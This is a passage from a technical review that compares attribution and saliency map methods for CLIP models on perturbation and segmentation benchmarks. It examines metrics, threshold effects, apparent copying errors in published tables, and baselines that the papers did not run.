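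Another reason for caution about the SigLIP scores is that the maps were corrected. Bousselham and colleagues saw that all the methods gave high values to the same background areas of an image, whatever the text. They therefore computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set the original map to zero wherever the second exceeded 0.8. This makes the maps look better, but if SigLIP does use those positions, it also hides that fact. It is unclear how much the correction contributed to the scores.

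#### Layers and training

Most of LeGrad's performance on larger models comes from the intermediate layers. On ViT-L/14 with the true class, a version that used only the final layer's features and kept negative gradients had a positive area of 20.80 and a negative area of 47.81. Adding the intermediate layers improved these to 16.80 and 52.01, and also clipping negative gradients improved them further, to 15.23 and 54.48. On ViT-B/16, however, LeGrad did best on the negative test with fewer layers.

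Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of layers in Grad-ECLIP on ViT-B/16. When CLIP had to find the COCO image that matched a caption, IMD was 0.033 with the last layer alone, −0.044 with the last four and −0.183 with the last eight. They concluded that using only the last layer is best. That may be right for ViT-B/16, but LeGrad's results give reason to check it on larger models.

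Training also affects how explanation methods rank, so rankings from supervised transformers are a poor guide to CLIP. Bousselham and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained as an ordinary ImageNet classifier as well as OpenCLIP models. In the negative test, LeGrad beat the 2021 Chefer method by only 0.04 points on the classifier, compared with 2.33 points on the OpenCLIP model of the same size. Rollout clearly beat raw attention on the classifier but lost to it on all four OpenCLIP models.

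### The odd Grad-CAM result

Using the true class instead of the predicted one lowers Grad-CAM's positive area on ViT-B/16 from 36.52 to 22.86 and raises its negative area from 32.01 to 45.26. No other map's areas change by more than about two points on that model.

The change is too large to be a normal effect of the choice of class. That choice alters the map only when CLIP misclassifies the image, and OpenCLIP's ViT-B-16 classifies about 70% of images correctly, so the whole fall of 13.66 points must come from the other 30%. On those images, average accuracy along the curve would have to differ by about 46 percentage points between the two maps. CLIP misclassifies all of them before masking, so masking in the order of the predicted-class map would have to correct nearly half of its mistakes. For the 2021 Chefer method, head decomposition and LeGrad, the same calculation gives a difference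 of about 3 to 4 points.

More likely, the two columns describe different versions of Grad-CAM. The three versions that Bousselham and colleagues compared all had positive areas between 22.54 and 24.20 with the true class. Zhao and colleagues' Grad-CAM, also on ViT-B/16, had deletion areas of 0.352 with the predicted class and 0.342 with the true one, about the difference one would expect. The 36.52 might come from a less suitable layer and is probably best ignored.

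On ViT-H/14, Grad-CAM's positive area only moves from 40.98 to 40.91. Grad-CAM is barely better than chance on this model, and a map that hardly depends on the text would give almost the same result for either class. AttentionCAM shows the same pattern at all four model sizes. The choice of layer may again be the cause, since Bousselham and colleagues name the best layer only for ViT-B/16. The choice of class still matters for better maps on ViT-H/14, where LeGrad and head decomposition both improve by about a point on the positive test when they use the true class.

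### Grad-ECLIP on class names and captions

Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP against seven other maps on CLIP ViT-B/16. They removed or restored 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps, but they don't say in the main text what filled the missing pixels. The ImageNet columns below use top-1 accuracy and maps of the true class. The COCO columns use whole captions and recall at 1 for finding the image that matches a caption.

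| Map | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet IMD | COCO deletion | COCO insertion | COCO IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.171 | 0.125 | −0.046 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.195 | 0.129 | −0.065 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.172 | 0.103 | −0.069 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | 0.179 | 0.147 | −0.033 |
| Chefer 2021 (GAME) | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.171 | 0.154 | −0.017 |
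| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.142 | −0.037 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.033 |

Grad-ECLIP comes first in every column here, but results are closer in other versions of the test. With the predicted class on ImageNet, CLIP Surgery is slightly ahead of it on insertion (0.373 against 0.367). When the task is to find an image's caption, MaskCLIP has a slightly better deletion area at recall 1 (0.152 against 0.155), and the 2021 Chefer method has a slightly better insertion area (0.210 against 0.206). Because the test stops halfway, a negative IMD doesn't mean that a map is worse than chance.

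Grad-ECLIP's loosened attention weights matter more for COCO captions than for ImageNet. Without any spatial weights, its IMD falls from 0.137 to 0.118 on ImageNet, where it would still rank first, and from 0.033 to 0.001 on COCO, where it would rank below MaskCLIP.

#### Why CLIP Surgery's two scores diverge

CLIP Surgery's almost even values over an object worsen its deletion score more than its insertion score. Suppose a dog covers 60 of the 196 patches, its head covers 20 of those, and CLIP recognises the dog as long as at least 8 head patches are visible. With a map that ranks the head first, CLIP recognises the dog after 8 patches are inserted and stops recognising it after 13 are deleted. With a map that is flat over the dog, only about one in three of the patches inserted or deleted comes from the head, so recognition takes about 24 insertions and is lost after about 39 deletions.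 The flat map is therefore about 16 patches late in insertion and 26 late in deletion. The difference would be wider if CLIP needed fewer head patches.

On COCO, CLIP Surgery no longer scores well on insertion either, and its IMD becomes negative. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. Part of the reason may be that a caption often names several things in different parts of the picture, and a flat map doesn't rank them usefully. MaskCLIP also plots similarity to the text and keeps a small positive IMD, so plotting similarity can't be the whole explanation.

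Subtracting the deletion areas from the insertion areas shows that the original table swaps two COCO IMDs, those for image retrieval at recall 5 and text retrieval at recall 1. Anyone who uses the table's COCO figures should recompute the IMDs.

#### Significance tests on steps

Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for Grad-ECLIP's deletion and IMD results on ImageNet. They used paired t-tests to compare the best two methods, pairing the values of the two curves at each step. The sample size is therefore 100, the number of steps, although the curves summarise 50,000 images.

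A paired t-test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the images at neighbouring steps differ in only 0.5% of their pixels, so each step adds very little new information. The test also can't show whether another sample of photographs would give the same ranking, which is what a reader wants to know, because it only measures whether one curve tends to stay below the other along its length.

The main deletion result on ImageNet holds even without the t-test. An image's deletion area lies between 0 and 1, so the areas for two maps of the same image differ by at most 1. The standard error of the average difference over 50,000 images therefore can't exceed about 1/√50,000, or 0.0045. Grad-ECLIP's lead over MaskCLIP is 0.039, more than eight times that limit.

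The result on COCO is less certain. Grad-ECLIP leads MaskCLIP by only 0.007 on deletion, on a much smaller set of images. The p-value is again below 0.001, but it is unclear whether the lead would hold if the images were resampled. Zhao and colleagues also tested deleting and inserting words of the caption. Grad-ECLIP again came first, but those p-values are based on only five steps.

### Cluster-based Concept Importance

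Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026), introduced a method that computes its map by masking. Cluster-based Concept Importance, or CCI, groups an image's patch embeddings into clusters of similar patches, seven in their illustration. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer and head, and records the drop in CLIP's score. If S is the original score and S_k the score with cluster k blocked, every patch in that cluster gets the value

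w_k = (S − S_k) / Σ_j (S − S_j)

Agarwal and colleagues tested CCI on ViT-B/16 with the same step size and number of steps as Zhao and colleagues. They replaced deleted pixels with random noise and started insertion from a blank canvas.

| Test | Deletion, Grad-ECLIP | Deletion, CCI | Insertion, Grad-ECLIP | Insertion, CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1, true class | 0.246 | 0.181 | 0.384 | 0.418 |
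| COCO image retrieval, recall at 1 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| COCO image retrieval, recall at 5 | 0.267 | 0.106 | 0.320 | 0.351 |
| COCO text retrieval, recall at 1 | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.206 | 0.222 |

For image retrieval on COCO at recall 5, the deletion area falls by 60% (lower is better), while the insertion area rises by only 10%.

However, the scores for the older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues after rounding, in both the ImageNet and the COCO tables. A fresh run with random noise would be unlikely to match them so closely, so Agarwal and colleagues probably copied them. If Zhao and colleagues used a different fill, some of CCI's deletion gain may come from the noise. Jain and colleagues found that noise and black gave similar results on a ResNet, which suggests the effect is small, but CLIP may behave differently. Rerunning Grad-ECLIP with the noise fill would show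 how much the fill changes its score.

#### Whether masking gives CCI an advantage

CCI searches for the patches whose removal lowers the score most, and maps that find these patches do well on a deletion test. This gives CCI an advantage, but hardly an unfair one, because if a faithful map should match the effect of removing a region, measuring that effect is a sensible way to make one. CCI and the test also differ in detail. CCI blocks attention and records the cosine, while the test overwrites pixels and records accuracy or recall.

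Clustering may help CCI as much as masking does. It gives similar patches the same value, so the test tends to remove the whole dog before any of the lawn. In the earlier four-patch example, this kind of order scored better on deletion, while an order that mixed different kinds of evidence scored better on insertion. CCI's large gains on deletion and modest gains on insertion fit that pattern. One could check this by keeping CCI's clusters but giving each the average Grad-ECLIP value of its patches. If that map scored almost as well as CCI's, clustering would account for most of the gains.

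#### CLIP's use of background

Agarwal and colleagues also used CCI to estimate how often the background causes CLIP's errors. They separated objects from backgrounds with GroundedSAM, a segmentation tool that takes text prompts, and checked which of the two overlapped more with the CCI map for CLIP's predicted class. By this count, the background caused 9.1% of errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals. CounterAnimals is a set of animal photographs that its creators split into easy and hard parts to expose reliance on background, but the share was similar in the easy part (6.23%) and the hard part (7.26%). Confusion between classes that GPT-4o judged to look similar accounted for 46.6% of errors on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals.

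They then used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, and by more than 50 for some classes. Yet CCI attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background.

The editing may have damaged some objects, which would explain part of the fall. The shares of errors attributed to background may also be too low, even if every map is faithful, because the count misses errors caused by the removal of the original background. Suppose CLIP relies partly on water to recognise a shark, and the edited picture shows the shark in a living room. The score for "shark" falls, and another class may win because of the animal's shape. The map for that class will mark the animal and can't mark the missing water, so the error counts as object-driven.

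### A comparison by outsiders

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared eleven maps on a ResNet-50, a supervised vision transformer and CLIP ViT-B/32 in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (CVPR 2026 workshop). They sampled 5,000 ImageNet validation images and kept only those that the model classified correctly, so the predicted class was always the true class. They used the model's confidence to score insertion and deletion. They discarded CLIP's text encoder and don't explain what supplied the class scores in its place, though precomputed text vectors would work.

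Grad-CAM is the only map that also appears in the other tests. Most of the rest are older methods that assign a gradient to every pixel. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies. Occlusion covers small squares of the image one at a time and records how much confidence falls. These are the CLIP scores from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, with the difference between the two areas added.

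| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.397 | 0.068 | 0.329 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.360 | 0.067 | 0.293 |
| Guided IG | 0.307 | 0.065 | 0.242 |
| IG-IDGI | 0.295 | 0.062 | 0.233 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.298 | 0.068 | 0.230 |
| Blur IG | 0.268 | 0.066 | 0.202 |
| Occlusion | 0.289 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.384 | 0.248 | 0.136 |
| Plain gradients | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
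| Guided Backpropagation | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Random-direction IG | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.059 |

Grad-CAM is second on insertion and last on deletion. Even random-direction IG, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound, has less than half of Grad-CAM's deletion area. The shape of the removed regions probably explains much of this. On ViT-B/32, a patch-level map has only 49 cells, so Grad-CAM removes compact areas, whereas pixel gradients scatter small holes over the whole image. Van Woerden and colleagues found that fine dots did far more damage to this CLIP model than a single block of the same area. A low deletion area here may therefore reflect little more than how scattered the map is.

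Occlusion's deletion score is also relevant to the question about CCI. Occlusion computes its map by masking, but only Grad-CAM scored worse, so masking alone doesn't guarantee a good deletion score.

The overall rankings are less reliable than the separate scores. Kowsar and colleagues rank each map on six measures and average the ranks. In the main paper, SmoothGrad comes first for CLIP on ImageNet with an average rank of 2.83, and Grad-CAM gets 6.17. In the supplement, IG-IDGI comes first with 3.33, Grad-CAM gets 3.67, and SmoothGrad gets 5.50. Recomputing the ranks from the six scores gives the supplement's numbers, so the main paper's advice to use SmoothGrad for CLIP on natural images lacks support. Two of the six measures, one based on confidence and one on correct classification, have identical values throughout the ImageNet tables. At least one set of values is probably a copying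 error, and the averages count the same values twice.

Kowsar and colleagues also tested ten sets of medical images, where Occlusion did best overall on an adapted CLIP. They attribute the different rankings on CLIP and the supervised transformer to training, because they say both models use 32-pixel patches. But their supplement lists 16-pixel patches for the supervised ImageNet model, so patch size could explain some of the difference on ImageNet.

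### Rankings that hold across papers

Only the tests by Bousselham and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues share enough maps to compare their rankings. Agarwal and colleagues' scores for older methods add no independent evidence if they were copied. The table compares maps by negative minus positive area in the OpenCLIP and SigLIP columns, and by IMD in the ViT-B/16 columns from Zhao and colleagues. All columns use the true class, except on COCO, where they use the caption and recall at 1 for image retrieval.

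| Ranking | OpenCLIP, four sizes | SigLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer 2021 above raw attention and Rollout | All four | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chefer 2021 above Grad-CAM | All four | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM above raw attention | Only ViT-L/14 | No | Yes | No |
| Rollout above raw attention | None | Yes | Yes, by 0.006 | No |

The 2021 Chefer method beats Grad-CAM and the simpler attention maps in every test by two groups that were trying to outdo it. This is the best-supported ranking on CLIP. The order among the weaker maps changes with the model and the task, so a paper has shown little if its method beats only Grad-CAM or raw attention.

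LeGrad, head decomposition, Grad-ECLIP and CCI all score better than the 2021 Chefer method on combined measures, but the evidence for each comes from a single research group. LeGrad and head decomposition nearly tie at all four model sizes, but this is also one group's result. CCI's lead over Grad-ECLIP depends on scores that may come from a test that filled the removed parts of the image differently.

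None of these papers compares LeGrad or head decomposition with Grad-ECLIP or CCI. All three groups report results for the 2021 Chefer method, but the newer methods can't be ranked by their leads over it, because the tests use different model weights and erase different amounts of the image. Testing all four methods on one model, with two fills and a random order, would allow a direct comparison and take far less work than designing a fifth method.

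## Running a segmentation test

A segmentation test takes less computation than a perturbation test, because the tester computes each map once and never alters the image. The test treats pixels with high map values as the object and those with low values as the background, then scores how well this rough outline agrees with one that a person drew. Drawing the outlines took most of the labour, and papers on CLIP reuse the same few collections. The results depend heavily on the threshold above which a pixel counts as part of the object, but papers often describe this choice only briefly.

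### From a map to an outline

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write the true class into a prompt, such as "A photo of a dog", and compute the map for that text.
2. Enlarge the grid of patch values to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly.
3. Rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. Choose a cut and mark every pixel above it.
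5. Compare the marked pixels with the object mask.

The tester uses the true class in the prompt even when CLIP would classify the image differently. If CLIP classifies a photo of a dog as a sheep, the tester still computes the map for "dog" and expects it to cover the dog.

The patch grid limits how accurate the outline can be. With 16-pixel patches, a 16-by-16-pixel object can sit across the corner where four patches meet. If the tester marks all four, the object fills only a quarter of the marked area. Interpolation softens the edges of the patches but adds no information about where the object ends. The mask also has to go through the same resizing and cropping as the photograph, or the two won't line up.

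Papers differ most in the fourth step. Chefer and colleagues, whose 2020 protocol later papers follow, use each map's mean value as its threshold when they compute pixel accuracy. Bousselham and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for every map. Gandelsman and colleagues write only that they apply a threshold, and they refer readers to Chefer's work for details of the metrics.

### The images and their labels

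Four datasets account for the localisation results on CLIP discussed here.

| Dataset | Size | Labels | CLIP results from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Segmentation | 4,276 images in 445 categories | Object masks | Gandelsman and colleagues, Bousselham and colleagues |
| ImageNet-S | 12,419 validation images in 919 categories | Object masks | Zhao and colleagues |
| OpenImagesV7 | 36,702 validation images with 5,827 class labels | Points on and off each object | Bousselham and colleagues |
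| PASCAL Context | Scenes with many classes | A class for each pixel | Bu and Gandelsman |

The names ImageNet-S and ImageNet-Segmentation are easy to confuse. Bousselham and colleagues label their results "ImageNet-S", but their text describes ImageNet-Segmentation and gives its image count, 4,276.

OpenImagesV7 is annotated with points instead of outlines. A positive point lies on an object of the named class, and a negative point doesn't. Bousselham and colleagues compute one map for each class in the image, threshold it at 0.5, and check which points fall in the area above the threshold. They use only classes that appear in the image, so they don't test what a map for "a bicycle" looks like when the image has no bicycle.

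### What each score rewards

Once the tester has cut the map, every pixel falls into one of four groups. Let TP be the number of marked object pixels, FP the marked background pixels, FN the unmarked object pixels and TN the unmarked background pixels. Then

Pixel accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the marked region and the object overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Pixel accuracy also counts unmarked background as correct, so maps that mark very little can score well. If the object fills 30% of the image, an empty map has a pixel accuracy of 70% and an IoU of 0.

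The "mean" in mIoU can be the average of the object's IoU over images, or the average of one IoU for the object and another for the background. Under the second definition, the empty map scores 35%, because it gets 70% for the background and 0 for the object. A reported mIoU is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which average it used.

Average precision avoids choosing a cut by trying all of them. At each cut, precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object that is marked. Lowering the cut one pixel at a time gives

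AP = Σ_k (recall_k − recall_(k−1)) · precision_k

and mAP is the mean over images. AP reaches 1 when every object pixel has a higher value than every background pixel.

The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point lies inside the mask. The energy pointing game divides the sum of the map's values inside the mask by their sum over the whole image, so a map with the same value everywhere scores the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

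| Score | What raises it | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | Few errors of either kind; marking little when the object is small | Whether the errors fall on the object or the background |
| IoU of the object | Covering the whole object without spilling over | The order of pixels on the same side of the cut |
| AP | Ranking object pixels above background pixels | The size of the values |
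| Pointing game | Putting the single highest value on the object | Everything except the highest point |
| Energy pointing game | Keeping the map's total value inside the object | How much of the object the map covers |

A map with one bright patch on the dog's nose and zeros elsewhere gets a perfect score on both pointing games but a very low IoU. A map that covers the whole dog evenly, with low values over the rest of the image, gets a high IoU but a mediocre energy score. Both results are correct because the scores measure different properties.

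### One map and several outlines

Suppose a map gives six patches the values 1.0, 0.4, 0.35, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, and the first three patches are the object. The map ranks the patches perfectly, but the segmentation still depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

A threshold of 0.5 marks only the first patch as object, so the IoU is 1/3. A threshold at the mean of the six values, about 0.317, marks exactly the first three patches, so the IoU is 1. Taking the square root of every value changes them to about 1.0, 0.63, 0.59, 0.32, 0.22 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 then also gives an IoU of 1.

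Rescaling can also change the result when the threshold is the mean. Squaring the original values gives 1.0, 0.16, 0.1225, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0. Their mean is about 0.216, which only the first patch exceeds, so the IoU falls to 1/3.

| Values | IoU, cut at 0.5 | IoU, cut at the mean | Energy pointing game | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Square roots | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
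| Squares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.99 | 1 |

Squaring the map raises its energy pointing game score but lowers its IoU, because it concentrates the map on its brightest patch and shrinks the outline.

AP stays at 1 throughout because, like deletion, insertion and IMD, it depends only on the order of the patches, which never changes. This is true of AP only if the tester ranks the object's values alone. Some scripts may also score the background as one minus the map and rank both sets of values together, in which case rescaling can change AP.

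This matters for CLIP because the maps differ so much in spread. Raw attention often has a few very bright points. After rescaling to the range 0 to 1, a single background patch three times as bright as anything on the dog pushes the entire dog below 0.5. A broad map like CLIP Surgery's loses little when cut at 0.5. A fixed cut therefore favours methods with broadly spread values, whether or not they rank the patches better.

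It would be fairer to choose a separate threshold for each method, using images kept out of the test, or to plot IoU against the threshold for all methods. Either is easy once the tester has the maps.

### Scores on ImageNet-Segmentation

The following table combines results from two papers, given in percent. LRP is the older form of relevance propagation, and partial LRP stops before it reaches the input.

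| Map | mAP | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 54.37 | 33.57 | 52.81 |
| Partial LRP | 72.29 | 40.71 | 61.49 |
| Rollout | 74.47 | 40.64 | 60.63 |
| Raw attention | 76.05 | 43.83 | 65.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.30 | 44.50 | 70.27 |
| Chefer's method | 78.29 | 47.47 | 69.21 |
| Head decomposition, from Gandelsman and colleagues | 81.61 | 54.50 | 75.21 |
| Head decomposition, from Bousselham and colleagues | 81.4 | 40.26 | 73.01 |
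| LeGrad | 82.49 | 58.66 | 77.52 |

The first six rows appear in both papers, and all eighteen numbers match to two decimals. Gandelsman and colleagues published first, so Bousselham and colleagues may have copied these rows. Both groups may instead have run the same code on the same model with the same cut, but that would make it harder to explain why their rows for head decomposition differ.

If they did copy the rows, their table may mix two thresholds. They report using 0.5 for all methods, but the copied rows would use whatever threshold Gandelsman and colleagues chose, perhaps the mean, as in the protocol they cite. The table would then be a poor basis for comparing LeGrad with Grad-CAM or Chefer's method on mIoU.

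#### Two scores for head decomposition

Head decomposition has an mIoU of 54.50 in one paper and 40.26 in the other, though its mAP is nearly the same in both. With the lower mIoU, it ranks seventh of eight maps on that score, just behind Rollout, but second on the other two scores. LeGrad leads it by 18.40 mIoU points using the lower figure and 4.16 using the higher, and by about one point on mAP in either case.

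Bousselham and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and a threshold of 0.5. Gandelsman and colleagues studied three sizes of OpenCLIP but don't say beside their segmentation results which size or threshold they used. They also subtracted the average map over all ImageNet class descriptions, a step Bousselham and colleagues don't mention in describing their segmentation test.

The scores do reveal how the outlines differ. Assume that both papers pooled the pixels of all images, used the same masks and reported the object's IoU. If E is the share of wrong pixels, the share of correctly marked object pixels is

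TP = E · IoU / (1 − IoU)

For Gandelsman and colleagues, E is 24.79% and TP is 29.7% of all pixels. For Bousselham and colleagues, E is 26.99% and TP is 18.2%. The second set of outlines therefore covers fewer object pixels, by 11.5% of the image. But the total error is only 2.2 points higher, so these outlines must also include fewer background pixels, by 9.3% of the image. Together, these differences make the marked area smaller by about a fifth of the image. If mIoU averages the object and the background instead, the same reasoning gives a reduction of about 24% of the image, provided that the objects fill less than half of it.

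A stricter threshold would shrink the outlines in this way. So would a more peaked map with the same threshold, which might result from using a different CLIP model or leaving out the subtraction. Neither paper includes a comparison that would distinguish these explanations. The nearly equal mAP suggests that the two versions rank the pixels about equally well, so the score of 40.26 is weak evidence that head decomposition localises objects badly.

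#### The same baselines elsewhere

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* compares its maps with a similar list of baselines on ImageNet. Its main map, which tries to separate the object from its context, scores 60.22 mIoU and 84.86 mAP, compared with 57.14 and 82.89 without the separation. The paper reports that this map beats Grad-CAM by 8.5 points of mIoU and Rollout by 19.6 points of mAP.

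In the table above, Grad-CAM has 44.50 and Rollout 74.47. One of these scores is seven points better, and the other nine points worse, than the score reported elsewhere for a baseline of the same name. Both differences exceed LeGrad's 4.16-point lead, so it isn't safe to rank maps from different papers by mIoU, even when the papers list baselines with the same names.

Training changes the ranking of explanation methods, as it did in the perturbation tests. On a vision transformer trained as an ImageNet classifier, Chefer and colleagues measured an mIoU of 55.42 for Rollout and 46.37 for raw attention. On CLIP, raw attention scores higher, with 43.83 compared to 40.64 for Rollout.

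### Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet-S

Zhao and colleagues tested nine maps on CLIP ViT-B/16, including a version of Grad-ECLIP without its spatial weights.

| Map | IoU | AP | Pixel accuracy | Energy pointing game | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.0013 | 0.2877 | 0.0278 | 0.1321 | 0.1219 |
| Rollout | 0.0110 | 0.3345 | 0.2524 | 0.2835 | 0.1375 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1251 | 0.4050 | 0.5457 | 0.3154 | 0.1845 |
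| Chefer 2021 (GAME) | 0.0890 | 0.4072 | 0.4765 | 0.4438 | 0.4706 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.2481 | 0.4557 | 0.7180 | 0.1408 | 0.4041 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.3471 | 0.4608 | 0.7546 | 0.3983 | 0.5759 |
| M2IB | 0.1474 | 0.4003 | 0.6194 | 0.3557 | 0.2640 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.2869 | 0.5662 | 0.7056 | 0.5997 | 0.8899 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.3314 | 0.5163 | 0.7365 | 0.4409 | 0.8356 |

The highest point of Grad-ECLIP's map lies on the object in 89% of images, far more often than for any other method. Grad-ECLIP also leads clearly on AP and the energy pointing game, which use the whole map and need no threshold. CLIP Surgery has the best pixel accuracy and IoU. Zhao and colleagues explain that these two scores favour maps with many high values inside the mask, which CLIP Surgery produces by covering the object almost evenly.

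Their comparison of the two versions of Grad-ECLIP supports this explanation. Removing the spatial weights makes the map broader and improves pixel accuracy and IoU, but worsens AP and both pointing game scores. Someone who tuned the method on IoU would therefore drop the spatial weights, even though they also improve IMD.

Zhao and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 593.3 for the pointing game. Comparing CLIP Surgery's hit count with that of Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights, the weaker of the two Grad-ECLIP versions, gives this number. The test counts each image as one observation, which is better than the same paper's t-tests on steps, but it doesn't account for both methods using the same images. The choice of test hardly matters here, because the lead is more than 25 percentage points on 12,419 images.

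#### A different pixel accuracy

The pixel accuracy column can't have its usual meaning. Raw attention on CLIP is sparse, so a high threshold marks very few pixels as object, and the resulting map should get nearly all of the background right. Its accuracy could be as low as 0.0278 only if objects filled about 97% of the average image.

Zhao and colleagues must have excluded the background somehow. Their remark about high values inside the mask could describe either the share of the object that the map covers or the map's average value on the object. The average seems more likely, because Rollout has 0.2524 in this column but only 0.0110 for IoU. If Rollout's map covered a quarter of the object, its IoU could be that low only if the map also marked a huge area of background.

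The scores on ImageNet-S and ImageNet-Segmentation aren't comparable, despite similar images and column names. Raw attention has an IoU of 0.13% in one table and an mIoU of 43.83% in the other. Differences in the cut, the model and the definition of the mean could all contribute to this gap.

### The large gap on OpenImagesV7

On OpenImagesV7, Bousselham and colleagues report the point version of mIoU, in percent. The first three columns are OpenCLIP models.

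| Map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | SigLIP-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 | 0.07 |
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 | 6.97 |
| AttentionCAM | 5.87 | 4.74 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| Chefer 2021 (CheferCAM) | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 | 1.94 |
| Head decomposition | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 | not tested |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 | 25.40 |

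LeGrad scores five times as high as head decomposition on ViT-B/16 and about twice as high on the larger models. Bousselham and colleagues take this as a sign that LeGrad recognises fine-grained detail, and it may well be better at finding the varied objects in these photographs. But on ViT-B/16, the two methods almost tied in the perturbation tests and differed by only one point of mAP on ImageNet-Segmentation. This test differs from those in its images and in having only one score, which depends on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

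The very low scores of the sparse maps also suggest that the threshold affects the results. Raw attention scores below 2% on every model, as one would expect if most of its maps had only a few points above 0.5. Scoring without a threshold, or with a separate threshold for each method, would show how much of the fivefold gap remains. Bousselham and colleagues report neither score for this dataset.

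Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all layers, as LeGrad does, raised its score on ViT-B/16 only from 8.72 to 9.51, so using many layers is not enough to explain LeGrad's advantage. LeGrad itself did better on OpenImagesV7 with more layers, up to a plateau, for all three OpenCLIP sizes. On ViT-B/16, however, it did better on the negative perturbation test with fewer layers.

AttentionCAM and the 2021 Chefer method have exactly the same score on ViT-B/16 but quite different scores on the larger models. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

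### Baselines nobody ran

An mIoU of 54.50 is hard to judge without knowing what a map made without CLIP would score. Three such maps are missing from the published tables.

The simplest baseline is a centred blob, which is also a useful control in perturbation tests. A fixed shape can overlap well with the subject. If the object is a square half as wide as the image, shifted sideways from the centre by an eighth of the image's width, a centred square of the same size overlaps it with an IoU of 0.6, higher than any object overlap in these tables. Real objects vary in size and shape, so a blob's average would be lower, perhaps much lower, but nobody has measured it on CLIP's test images. The centre of the image would also be a good baseline for the pointing game, in which Grad-CAM hits the object only 18% of the time.

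An all-foreground map marks every pixel, so its IoU equals the object's share of the image or, on OpenImagesV7, the share of points that are positive. If a quarter of the points were positive, this map would score 25% and beat every method except LeGrad on all three OpenCLIP models. In the energy pointing game on ImageNet-S, comparing MaskCLIP's score of 0.1408 with that of an even map would show whether MaskCLIP does better or worse than a map with no information.

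A class-blind saliency map comes from a separate program that finds whatever stands out in a picture, without using CLIP or the text. It is the hardest of the three to beat because it can follow the object's outline. Raw attention and Rollout are also class-blind, but they come from inside CLIP and suffer from its bright background points, so they are easier to beat. If a saliency program scored 60% on ImageNet-Segmentation, a CLIP map that scored 58% would show only that it finds the main object about as well as a program that doesn't use the text.

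### One central object can't test the text

ImageNet photographs usually have one main subject, and the test uses that subject as the target class. A method can therefore score well by highlighting the main subject whichever class it is given. Chefer and colleagues found strong evidence of this on their supervised transformer. Partial LRP, whose maps barely change with the class, reached an mIoU of 57.94, and Rollout, whose maps never change with the class, reached 55.42. Grad-CAM, whose maps do depend on the class, reached only 40.82. On CLIP, raw attention and Rollout had a higher mAP than Grad-CAM.

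Those results don't show whether Grad-CAM follows the text well. The test uses one text and one mask per image, so ignoring the text doesn't lower a map's score.

Photographs with two or more named objects help distinguish methods that follow the text from methods that ignore it. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a frisbee whose masks don't overlap. A method that ignores the text marks the same area for "a dog" and "a frisbee". Its IoU with each object is at most the fraction of the marked area that lies on that object, and these two fractions add up to at most 1. Its average IoU over the two objects is therefore at most 1/2, or 1/k for k objects that don't overlap, while a method that follows the text can reach 1.

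The tester can also compare the "frisbee" map with the dog's mask. If the "frisbee" map fits the dog almost as well as the "dog" map does, the method mostly finds dogs, or whatever is large and central, regardless of the text. This check only needs images with masks for at least two classes.

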